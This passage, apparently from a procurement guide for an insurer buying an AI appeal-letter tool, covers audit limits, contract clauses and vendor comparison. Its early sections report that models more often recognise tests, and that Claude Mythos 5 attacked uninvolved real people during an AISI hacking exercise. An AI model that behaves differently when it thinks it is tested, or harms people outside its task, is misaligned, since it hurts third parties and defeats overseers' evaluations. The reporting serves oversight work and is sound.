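cheema compares the figure of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, the share of audit transcripts in which recognising a test seemed to shape one of the model's choices, with those for earlier Claude models. They were 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The trend doesn't prove that audits of these models are wrong. A model can notice a test and behave exactly as it would otherwise, which is what Anthropic's published principles ask of Claude. What a reader needs is the size of the effect on behaviour, which is still missing.

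On December 2 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

In July, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had left internet access on, as it normally did then, and that the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

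Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise in simulation to find out why the model had tried to attack uninvolved people by tampering with software. In the reruns, it often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its arguments were bad. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the worst case, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

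A model's belief that it is only being tested can be wrong, and can serve as an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated. Good behaviour deserves less credit when the model thinks it is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. Better scores alone can't settle the disagreement, since either explanation would account for them.

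An auditor can at least report how often the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested, how the auditor measured this, and whether the model behaved differently when it did. For a letter-writing product, the auditor could give the model the same appeal twice, once as an ordinary file and once with an obvious sign of a test, such as a member named "Test Patient". If the model makes fewer errors on the second version, the auditor should distrust the model's results on files that look artificial.

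### When readers can't see the evidence

In 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The work shows what an auditor can learn from a company's private records and how little of it may reach the public.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's study ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

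In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

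The published evidence gives weaker support for the headline figure. Scores on Anthropic's capability index have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but different analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. A reader could reasonably conclude that progress has sped up, but has to trust METR for much of the case that its pace has doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that its private evidence is stronger than the case it was allowed to publish. He would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them acceptable in exchange for the report.

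The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the removed information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She declined to give it to the committee and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The reason is plausible, especially for a company that says AI progress is already too fast. But a company would give the same reason if the redactions hid something embarrassing, and only METR can tell readers which is more likely. An insurer is unlikely to get evidence that a parliamentary committee was refused.

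METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

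The public sentence was literally true on that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2, so an auditor reading only the published report would have had no reason to object. Staff and records help auditors catch this kind of statement, which no amount of testing the model would reveal. The statement may also have mattered to the company's safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

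METR had already disagreed publicly with Anthropic once that year. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. It objected, among other things, that the sample in a staff survey was too small and the questions too coarse. METR also noted that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, as readers might otherwise have assumed it had.

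Those disagreements are good evidence of METR's independence, but METR openly acknowledges the pressures on it. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the companies could veto the report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves and, until they approved the use of that information, leave without any announcement. METR also says it set a high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

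The option to withdraw without being named is the most troubling of these concessions. If a company can withdraw when it expects bad findings, the published reports will tend to describe the companies that did well. Nothing METR wrote suggests that this happened, but a fifth company could have taken part and left without appearing alongside the four named. A buyer can ask a vendor whether it has ever withdrawn from an outside assessment.

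### When the model changes after the audit

Even an accurate audit describes a product only as it was when tested. Anthropic did not send AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI's tests of Mythos 5 remained accurate, but customers using 5.1 had no AISI result for their model. A salesperson could still have truthfully said that AISI had tested "Claude Mythos".

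A finding can sometimes cover later versions if the auditor or the company sets out the conditions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 argued that its assessment would also hold for future models within a specified scope. Stating the scope is more useful than silently assuming that nothing important will change, because someone can check whether a new model falls within it.

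Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire, and want each one to list the assumptions it rests on. The insurer could apply the same idea without technical knowledge. If a finding rests on the assumption that the product searches the whole policy before drafting, and the vendor later limits the search to save money, the finding is no longer valid.

### A statement of limits

An auditor can put most of this on one page. The table gives a sample statement for an audit of an appeal-letter product, with invented details.

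| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Version 4.2 of the product, with the system prompt of October 3, 2026, policy search on and all filters on |
| Dates and hours | October 12 to 30, 2026; two auditors, 140 hours in total |
| Access given | The finished product, the model's full reasoning text, the system prompt, and 2,000 customer letters that the vendor selected |
| Access refused | The vendor refused to share complaints from other customers; the developer refused access to the weights and training data |
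| Not examined | Letters in Spanish, policies over 100 pages, deliberate attacks, and whether reviewers catch errors |
| Test of the method | We planted wrong exclusions in 40 letters and our checks caught 34 |
| Signs that the model recognised a test | 3% of reasoning texts mentioned a test; too few to compare error rates |
| Payment | The vendor paid a fixed fee before we began |
| Editing | The vendor corrected two factual errors and removed one paragraph on its search method; it could not change our conclusions |
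| The conclusion lapses if | The vendor changes the model, system prompt, search method or filters, and in any case on April 30, 2027 |

Some of these entries would worry the insurer. The vendor chose the 2,000 letters, so they may be its best ones. It also withheld the complaints, which are probably the fullest record of what goes wrong. But the insurer now knows about both problems, and it can use the "not examined" entry to decide what to test in its own trial, starting with Spanish. Without such a statement, the insurer couldn't tell whether an audit had covered even less.

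Vendors are most likely to resist the entry listing the access they refused, since a list of refusals looks bad. An integrator can't hand over model weights it doesn't have, so that refusal shouldn't count against it, but refusing to share its own complaints file can, particularly if it gives no reason.

Who could edit an audit report matters as much as who paid for it. Letting a vendor correct a wrong date improves the report, and the vendor needs some chance to protect its secrets. METR sent the four companies in its spring assessment a draft one week before publication, as notice rather than for approval, and made minor changes in response to comments. That arrangement is reasonable. But if a vendor can delete conclusions, a report without bad news is very weak evidence that the auditor found none.

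### "We found no evidence" and "we could have found it"

Audit reports often conclude that testing found no evidence of some problem. An auditor could truthfully write this after searching thoroughly or after hardly looking, so a buyer needs to know how likely the auditor was to find the problem if it existed.

Suppose the insurer believes there is a 20% chance that a product has a certain hidden fault. An audit then finds nothing. If *p* is the chance of a fault before the audit and *d* is the chance that the audit would have detected it, the chance that the fault is there anyway is

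p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

This assumes the auditor never reports a fault in a sound product. The table applies the formula to three of the success rates from the experiment with 56 models.

| How the auditor searched | Chance of detecting a fault | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't look | 0% | 20% |
| Plain chat | 35.5% | 14% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | about 10% |
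| Best tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 3% |

A clean audit using plain chat lowers the insurer's estimate only from 20% to 14%, which is much less reassurance than most people would take from the words "independent auditors found no evidence". A clean audit using the best tool on the easiest models lowers it to 3%, which might reasonably affect a purchase.

An auditor can estimate its own detection rate by planting faults or by checking its method against known cases. AISI compared an automated monitor that looks for models cheating in tests with examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. It used the comparison to estimate how many examples the monitor missed, and described its published counts as lower bounds. In the invented audit, the checks caught 34 of 40 planted errors, or 85%. With only 40 tries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 94%.

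An auditor that planted 40 errors and missed six detected 85% of them. Its detection rate could be well below that for errors nobody thought of, because the person who plants an error may choose one that is easy to recognise. Still, the insurer should give more weight to this auditor than to one that reports no evidence of problems and never tested its method.

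## What a buyer can secure by contract

Vendors rarely have a legal duty to keep logs for a customer, warn it of an update or list what their auditors did not examine, so the insurer usually gets these things only if the vendor agrees to them. Some advisers would say the insurer has little power to enforce its criteria, because a company buying one letter-writing tool has to accept the vendor's standard terms. Others would say vendors agree to more than they advertise when a customer asks for something specific. The experience of a much larger customer gives some support to both views.

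The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges purchasing for much of the US government. In March 2026 it drafted a standard clause for AI contracts, GSAR 552.239-7001, which partly carries out the disclosure rules in memorandum M-26-04. Vendors objected, GSA revised the clause in June, and vendors objected again. The final version has been in force since October 19.

### How vendors changed the federal clause

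The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), banned foreign AI, gave the government the right to use a system for any lawful purpose, and made the seller responsible for whatever its AI suppliers did. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that GSA released the draft in a routine update to its supplier contracts, without the usual rulemaking process, which left vendors very little time to respond.

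The June revision was narrower. According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to favour American models, limited the government's licence to the work in the contract, and protected vendors' trade secrets. PSC (2026), an association of federal contractors, welcomed several of these changes but called some duties unworkable. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) listed Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections. Palantir wanted GSA to drop the rule.

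The most detailed objections are in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The Coalition's members sell to the government, so it has an interest in lighter obligations, but it quotes the June text paragraph by paragraph and explains which requirements its members could not meet. The table compares the three versions of the clause on six points.

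| Subject | March draft | June revision | In force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, unless part of a common product or incidental to the purchase | Language-model products that the government buys and uses with its data, but not a contractor's internal tools |
| Truthful answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure them | The vendor must ensure them | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy |
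| Companies that supply the vendor | The vendor is responsible for their compliance | Due diligence in choosing and overseeing them | "Best efforts" at that due diligence |
| Reporting breaches of the clause | No general duty | Any known breach, within 72 hours | Material breaches, within 72 hours |
| The government's right to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
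| Cost of removing the system if the government ends the contract for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap, with the percentage left blank | At most 25% of the affected order |

GSA mostly conceded where it had asked vendors for guarantees. The Coalition correctly argued that no available language model can answer truthfully every time. The government lost little by dropping that guarantee, because a vendor that signed it would have breached the contract the first time its model invented a fact, and the government would then have had to ignore the breach or stop using language models.

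Other concessions were more serious. In March, vendors had to provide the tools the government needs to test their systems automatically. Now they only have to make their best efforts to do so, although they are well able to provide a test interface. GSA kept its right to run the tests and the deadlines for vendors to notify it of harmful changes, and it widened its right to stop using a product. But even GSA could not get vendors to guarantee how a model behaves.

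The clause is provisional. GSA issued it as a "deviation" from its regulations, and it stands until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking with another round of comments (K. Sophie Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, FedScoop, 2026). Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

### What the clause requires of vendors

Several of the duties require only "reasonable efforts" or "best efforts", which oblige a vendor to try but not to succeed. American courts disagree about whether "best efforts" is the stricter standard. Under either phrase, if the promised result doesn't arrive, the buyer has to show that the vendor didn't try hard enough, and the vendor holds most of the evidence.

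**Logs.** The clause requires a record of what an AI agent did between receiving a request and answering it. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) lists the contents: a summary of the intermediate actions, the model chosen for each step, the sources the system retrieved, and any access by human reviewers. The government must be able to retrieve all this through a documented interface. GSA also warned that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This warning is useful to the insurer too, because it discourages a vendor from offering a log as an explanation of why the model gave a particular answer.

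The duty has two weak points. It covers these steps only "to the extent" that the system performs and records them, so it requires little of a vendor whose system records little. And if a required feature doesn't exist when the government signs, the vendor may instead promise its best efforts to build it and offer a stopgap. Zava suggests asking for one real summary during the pilot and checking what is missing. For the insurer's product, the most important item to check for is the policy text that the product gave the model.

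Vendors also disputed who owns the logs. According to Alston Privacy, speakers at a public session in July wanted the government's ownership to exclude logs and other system-generated data. GSA partly agreed. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that the definition of government-owned output now excludes system-generated technical information. The insurer may need a log two years later to defend a letter, so it should secure the right to export and keep its logs, whoever owns them.

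**Notice of harmful changes.** A vendor must notify the government within seven days of identifying a material change that makes answers less accurate, increases bias or weakens safeguards. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and what harm the vendor found. The Coalition asked for an "efforts" qualifier on this duty, but no version includes one.

The seven days start when the vendor identifies the problem, which could be long after it began. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was a different kind of failure, but it took 72 days to find. Those days would not have counted under a seven-day rule like this one, so Anthropic would have been only two days late. At 20,000 letters a year, the insurer sends nearly 4,000 in 72 days.

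The vendor also decides what is "material". When Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep its text short, several weeks of internal tests had shown no problems, so the company had nothing to report until customers complained. A vendor that tests less will identify fewer harmful changes and send fewer notices. The insurer would do better to ask for notice of every change to the model, system prompt, filters or search method, so that notice doesn't depend on the vendor's judgment of the effect.

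**Time with a successor model.** Before a vendor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new models side by side. The overlap is at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. Zava recommends copying this term but warns that it doesn't guarantee access.

Fifteen days should be enough if the insurer has kept its 300 test appeals and the marked letters from the current model. It then only has to mark 300 new letters twice. At ten minutes per marking, that takes 100 hours, or a little over six working days for two people. If it also has to mark the current model's letters, the work takes more than 12 working days, and a 15-day window contains only about 11.

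The government may run its own automated tests on the system as deployed and configured for its users, including the prompts, filters and search tools as well as the model. Under GSA's March draft, the government owned the tests and did not have to show them to the vendor, which made it harder for a vendor to tune its product to the questions. A private buyer should keep its test files confidential for the same reason.

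The government can test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) also quoted Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who thought the final text was much better than the drafts but still saw some room for an official to put political pressure on a vendor. A vague standard also makes a test result hard to enforce, because the vendor can dispute what the result means.

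The insurer can avoid this by writing a maximum failure rate into the contract, a term that both sides could accept and a court could apply. For example, the vendor could agree that no more than 1% of letters will contain a severe failure, as the insurer defined it for its trial. The insurer could then draw 300 recent appeals at random and have the right to suspend the product if seven or more letters fail. A product with a true rate of 1% would fail this test only about 3% of the time, while one with a true rate of 3% would fail about 80% of the time. If the insurer ran the test every quarter, a product with a true rate of 1% would still fail at least once in about one year in eight, so the vendor could reasonably ask for a second sample before the insurer cancels.

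Crowell reports that the June revision expressly exempted vendors from disclosing proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets. The insurer has no use for the code or the weights, but "trade secrets" is a broader term that a vendor might apply to its error rates, system prompt or customer complaints. The contract should therefore list what the vendor may mark confidential but must still disclose, starting with test results for the product the insurer is buying.

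The documentation duty in both drafts also covered only "existing" commercial documents about known biases, limitations and performance measures. That information is close to what the insurer wants to know about failures, but a vendor that had never written its failures down had nothing to hand over. The insurer should ask for a new document and set a deadline for it.

**Conflicting terms and deletion.** The clause overrides any conflicting vendor terms, including click-through terms online. A small buyer should ask for the same rule, because otherwise the vendor could later undo what they negotiated by changing a web page. The clause also requires vendors to delete the government's data when the contract ends, including copies in fine-tuned models, search indexes and backups. The Coalition objected that backups run on fixed cycles and that a court may order a company to keep records. A written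 deletion schedule would be enough for the insurer, provided it has exported its logs first.

### When the vendor does not control the model

Most of the Coalition's objections arise because many government contractors are integrators or simply use other companies' models in their work. The Coalition says the major developers don't negotiate their standard terms, don't sign assurances for individual customers, and may announce model changes only in a public release note. A contractor that promised the government 30 days' notice would be promising something only the developer can deliver.

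The June revision gave contractors two ways to show that they had been careful. They could pass the government's terms on to their suppliers, which lawyers call flow-down, or obtain a signed statement from someone with authority at each supplier. The Coalition replied that neither was practical and offered alternatives:

- accept documents that developers already publish, such as SOC 2 reports and security certificates
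- excuse a contractor that made reasonable efforts to get a developer's cooperation and failed
- have GSA negotiate terms with the leading developers itself and publish a list of those that accept

The first two would shift the risk to the buyer. If the insurer accepted them in full, its integrator could meet a duty to explain the model's failures by forwarding a SOC 2 report, which doesn't cover those failures. The third is much better for buyers, because the customer with the most leverage would bargain once on behalf of everyone else, and hundreds of contractors wouldn't have to ask a developer the same questions.

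GSA instead narrowed the duty to pass terms on, which now covers only subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had asked for something similar, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", in a comment quoted by Will. The rule seems sensible for protecting data but does less for explainability, because a developer that never handles a customer's data can still be the only company that knows why its model invents citations.

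The clause has a separate rule for model retirements. If the developer sets the retirement date, the contractor has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and use its best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 61 days later. An integrator using all five business days would have told its customers on October 7. To give them a full 30 days with the replacement, it would have had to get its product working on the new model by October 31, which was possible only if it started at once. Zava also noticed that OpenAI planned to shut down its tool for running evaluations on the same November day, so a buyer that relied on it could have lost its means of testing just when it needed to test the replacement.

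The insurer should not accept "we don't control the model" as an answer to everything. The Coalition concedes that a contractor can document its own prompts, check that its system retrieves the right material, and review samples of its output. An appeal letter depends heavily on all three. An integrator can also choose a developer that announces model retirements early, or build the product so that it can switch models. The contract should make the integrator fully responsible for the parts it built and require it to promptly pass on whatever it learns about the rest.

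### Europe's model clauses ask for more explanation

The EU has published model contractual clauses for public bodies that buy AI systems from outside suppliers. The March 2025 version has a full form for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses are voluntary and cover only matters specific to AI, such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and audits. They leave payment, liability and intellectual property to the main contract, so a buyer that used the clauses alone would have little means of enforcing the duties they set out.

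They differ from the American clause most on explanations. Under the full form, the supplier must help the public body explain a particular outcome to the person affected. The supplier must identify the main factors behind the outcome and say what changes to the input would have produced a different one.

A supplier of a simple scoring system can meet both halves of this duty. For a language model, even specialists such as Lindsey and colleagues can meet the first half only some of the time. A supplier that agreed to it would probably ask the model for its reasons and pass them on, so the buyer would have a contractual right to a plausible explanation that may not be true. The second half is more realistic, because a supplier can change a file, run the model again and report the result.

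The insurer's contract could include that half by requiring the vendor, whenever a member disputes a letter, to rerun the file without the clause the letter cites and report whether the reason changed. Together with the log, this would give the insurer most of what it could check about a single letter. The American clause is more accurate about what a log can prove, but the European clause gives the buyer some help when a person asks for reasons.

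### What US banks have to do about vendors' models

Banks have bought models from vendors for decades, and their supervisors decided long ago that a vendor's secrecy does not excuse a bank from understanding what it uses. The main guidance, SR 11-7, issued in 2011, told banks to apply the same principles to vendors' models as to their own. They were to obtain test results, evidence of how the vendor had developed the model, and a statement of the model's limits, then compare its predictions with their own outcomes. If a vendor would not reveal its code, the bank was to rely more on testing how the output changed with the input. The bank also needed a plan in case the vendor withdrew the model.

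Almost all of this would suit the insurer. But on April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI models, the kinds most like the insurer's. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the stated reason, that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank therefore has model-risk guidance to follow when it buys a credit-scoring model, but has to work out its own approach when it buys a language model to write to the applicants it rejects.

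The exclusion takes away a bargaining tool, though the bank still has other duties, such as giving rejected applicants accurate reasons. Before the exclusion, a bank could tell a reluctant vendor that the bank's examiner would ask for the test results. The examiner had no power over most vendors but could make their product hard to sell, so vendors that wanted banks as customers learned to prepare the results.

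The NAIC's model bulletin suggests that, where appropriate, insurers' contracts with AI vendors include audit rights or access to audit reports and require vendors to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. An insurer can cite the bulletin when it asks a vendor for these terms, and other insurers in states that follow the bulletin have reason to ask for them too.

Contract terms also matter because insurance may not cover the losses. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard policies left significant gaps in coverage. The percentage is large partly because there were presumably few such lawsuits in 2021. The gaps matter more to a buyer whose vendor has capped its liability at a few months' fees.

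### What a small buyer can obtain

The table roughly estimates the insurer's chances of getting contract terms from an integrator that wants its business. It is based on what federal vendors accepted and resisted, not on a survey of private contracts.

| Term | Chance | What the insurer can do if refused |
|---|---|---|
| The name and version of the underlying model, with notice of every change | Good | Rerun a fixed set of files every week and look for differences |
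| The developer's retirement notices, within five business days | Good | Watch the developer's public retirement page |
| Permission to test the live product with its own files | Good, within usage limits | Run fewer tests through an ordinary account |
| Logs that include the policy text sent to the model | Good if the product already records it | Store what goes in and comes out, and check every cited clause |
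| Time with a successor model before the switch | Fair, probably as "reasonable efforts" | Have staff write the letters until the new model passes |
| A dated list of known failures, with rates | Fair, if confidential | Treat the rates as unknown and test for common failures |
| The right to leave without penalty after a failed test | Fair | Sign for a few months at a time |
| A signed assurance from the developer | Poor | Rely on its published reports and certificates |
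| The right to audit the developer | Poor | Look for a published audit and read what it left out |

A buyer has a good chance of securing terms that require little of the vendor and that the vendor can tell it has met. For example, an integrator that already keeps logs loses almost nothing by sharing them with the customer whose letters they describe. A buyer is unlikely to secure terms that depend on a company outside the contract. The insurer can avoid that problem by buying directly from a developer, but it may then face standard terms that nobody in the sales department can change.

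Two more terms take little effort to add but are easy to overlook. The insurer should have the right to name its vendor and share documents with regulators, whatever the confidentiality clause says, to avoid the situation the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association described. It should also test each right before relying on it, since a vendor that can't produce a log while trying to make a sale is unlikely to produce one during a dispute. Zava recommends retrieving a log, running a test on the production system and seeing the format of a deletion record before the purchase is final.

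When a vendor refuses a term, the insurer should ask why. The vendor can fix the problem if it hasn't been recording the information, but not if its developer won't disclose it. A vendor that refuses to state an error rate may still accept a shorter contract, or agree to make part of its fee depend on the results, as Sweeney advises.

Buyers can also negotiate as a group. US bank regulators' 2023 guidance on outside suppliers notes that this may give banks an advantage. A vendor would find it harder to turn away a dozen regional insurers with the same list of terms than to turn away one. The guidance also suggests that a bank with little bargaining power consider whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whether another supplier would do, and whether it could do the work itself.

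The insurer could also use a model with public weights. If the insurer or a host it trusts keeps a copy, the developer can't retire or alter that copy, so notice of changes and time to test a successor matter much less. The insurer then has to pay for hosting and decide when to update, and the model may write worse letters than the best closed models.

Some information that a vendor may refuse to provide has no good substitute. If the vendor won't reveal which policy passages its product gave the model, the insurer can check that a cited clause exists but not whether the model received it. The insurer could still use the product for letters that only acknowledge an appeal or give its status. For letters that tell a member why she lost, the template with the reviewer's own reason would be the safer purchase.

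## Comparing two vendors step by step

Once the insurer knows which terms each vendor will accept, it still has to choose between them. It can copy its questions from lists that several organisations have published.

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a form that US state and local governments give to vendors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is a much longer self-assessment in which vendors must also justify their answers. It has 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* has criteria for public buyers. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Procurement Guide* has contract terms for criminal justice agencies, with a second tier for systems that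 carry substantial risk.

The table compares what they cover. For the Cloud Security Alliance, it describes the controls behind the questions, as set out in the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026).

| Source | Explanation | Known failures | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI Coalition | How the system explains its predictions, and who can understand them | The errors it makes, and the conditions that make them likelier | Whether anyone has studied its bias or accuracy, and whether the buyer can read the study |
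| Cloud Security Alliance | How much explainability the service needs, how much it has, and the exceptions | Documented limitations; a control called "Model Failure" mostly concerns backups and spare capacity | An independent assessment every year, for which a SOC 2 or ISO 42001 report can serve as evidence |
| Open Contracting Partnership | Explainability features, especially where decisions affect citizens | Known failure modes | "Audit readiness" and logs |
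| Council on Criminal Justice | Plain-language documentation and, for complex systems, explanations of individual cases | Any known limitations or failure modes | Access for auditors; in the second tier, independent validation and audit rights for outside experts |

A vendor whose product invents a plausible reason afterwards could answer the questions about explanation well, because none of them requires evidence that the explanation is true. The Alliance's guidelines mention tools such as SHAP and LIME, but these produce only input scores. The lists also barely cover what an audit left out. The Alliance comes closest by telling auditors to check that an outside assessment covered the systems used for training and deployment.

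IEEE 3119 is a 177-page standard that the engineering association IEEE (2025) wrote for governments that buy commercial AI. IEEE's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* lists the six stages of the standard's purchasing process: defining the problem, preparing the request for bids, evaluating the vendor, evaluating the product, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. The insurer can likewise judge the vendor and the product separately, since an honest company can sell a poor product. A related IEEE training course includes 26 tools, among them rubrics for scoring vendors.

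Vendors may give incomplete answers even to good questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had filled in. Of these, 21 gave no performance results, although 18 of the 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, which made the products hard to compare. Vendors were much better at describing what their products were for. All of them had chosen to submit a FactSheet, so other vendors may disclose even less.

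In interviews, vendors said they withheld information partly because competitors can use public records laws to get whatever a vendor sends to a government agency. A private insurer can promise confidentiality, so it can reasonably expect fuller answers.

### Setting the stakes

Before looking at either vendor, the insurer should write down who could be hurt by an error in its intended use of the model, how badly, whether anyone would catch the error in time, and whether the harm could be undone. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Solicitation tips for AI* adds two questions for the buyer's staff: what performance would be "good enough" for this use, and what they will do when the model gives a poor answer.

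An error in an appeal letter could make a member lose her last chance to get a treatment covered, and a hurried reviewer might miss it. The insurer decides that a product is good enough if its true rate of severe failures is no more than 1%. A product that meets this standard could still, by bad luck, have more than three failures in a trial of 300 letters. The insurer will therefore rule a product out only if seven or more letters fail, the same limit it would write into the contract. If no product is good enough, it will use the template with the reviewer's own reason.

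### Fixing the minimum requirements

A minimum requirement is a condition that a vendor must meet to stay in the competition, however good it is at everything else. The insurer should set only a few, connect each one to a particular harm, and tell vendors about them before they bid.

This example compares two invented vendors, Alder and Birch, and **all figures for them are illustrative**. Alder's model scores 91% on a public benchmark for reading contracts, and Birch's scores 86%. Alder publishes little, while Birch publishes more and has given an auditor access. They charge the same price.

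The insurer has already tried both products on 300 old appeals. Neither vendor charged for the trial, but the insurer wisely kept it separate from its claims system. Gisele Waters, who chaired the development of IEEE 3119, warned on a podcast from NASPO (2025), an association of US state purchasing officials, that free pilots can be dangerous. A buyer can't easily drop a product once it is part of the buyer's systems.

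| Minimum requirement | Alder's first bid (illustrative) | Birch's first bid (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| No more than six severe failures in 300 letters | Met: three | Met: four |
| A log of the reviewer's notes and policy passages the model received | Not met: the log holds only the finished letter | Met |
| A dated list of known failures, with the conditions for each | Not met: "may produce inaccurate information" | Met: nine failures |
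| Notice of every change, and the right to repeat the trial | Met | Met |
| For any outside test the vendor cites, the tester's name and a statement of what the test left out | Not met: "independently tested" | Met |

The insurer tells Alder that it has failed three of the five requirements and gives it two weeks to respond. Alder's product already looks up the policy passages, so adding them to the log is easy. Alder also sends a list of four known failures, which describes the conditions for each but gives no failure rates. It won't name its outside tester, so it withdraws the claim of independent testing.

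Alder now meets all five requirements, though only just. If it had refused to change the log, the insurer would have ruled it out without adding up any scores.

### Grading the evidence

Next, the insurer has to decide how far to believe each claim. It can give each one a credit between 0 and 1, depending on the evidence behind it. The table's example is the claim that a product rarely cites a clause that isn't in the policy.

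| Evidence | Example | Credit (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | A salesperson says it almost never happens | 0 |
| Vendor's document | A dated report gives two failures in 400 letters | 0.25 |
| Reproducible result | The vendor also supplies the files, settings and marking rules, and someone else gets a similar result | 0.5 |
| Buyer's own test | The insurer checks the clauses in letters about its own old appeals | 0.75 |
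| Independent audit with non-public access | An auditor tests the product, reads the vendor's logs and customer complaints, and states what the audit left out | 1 |

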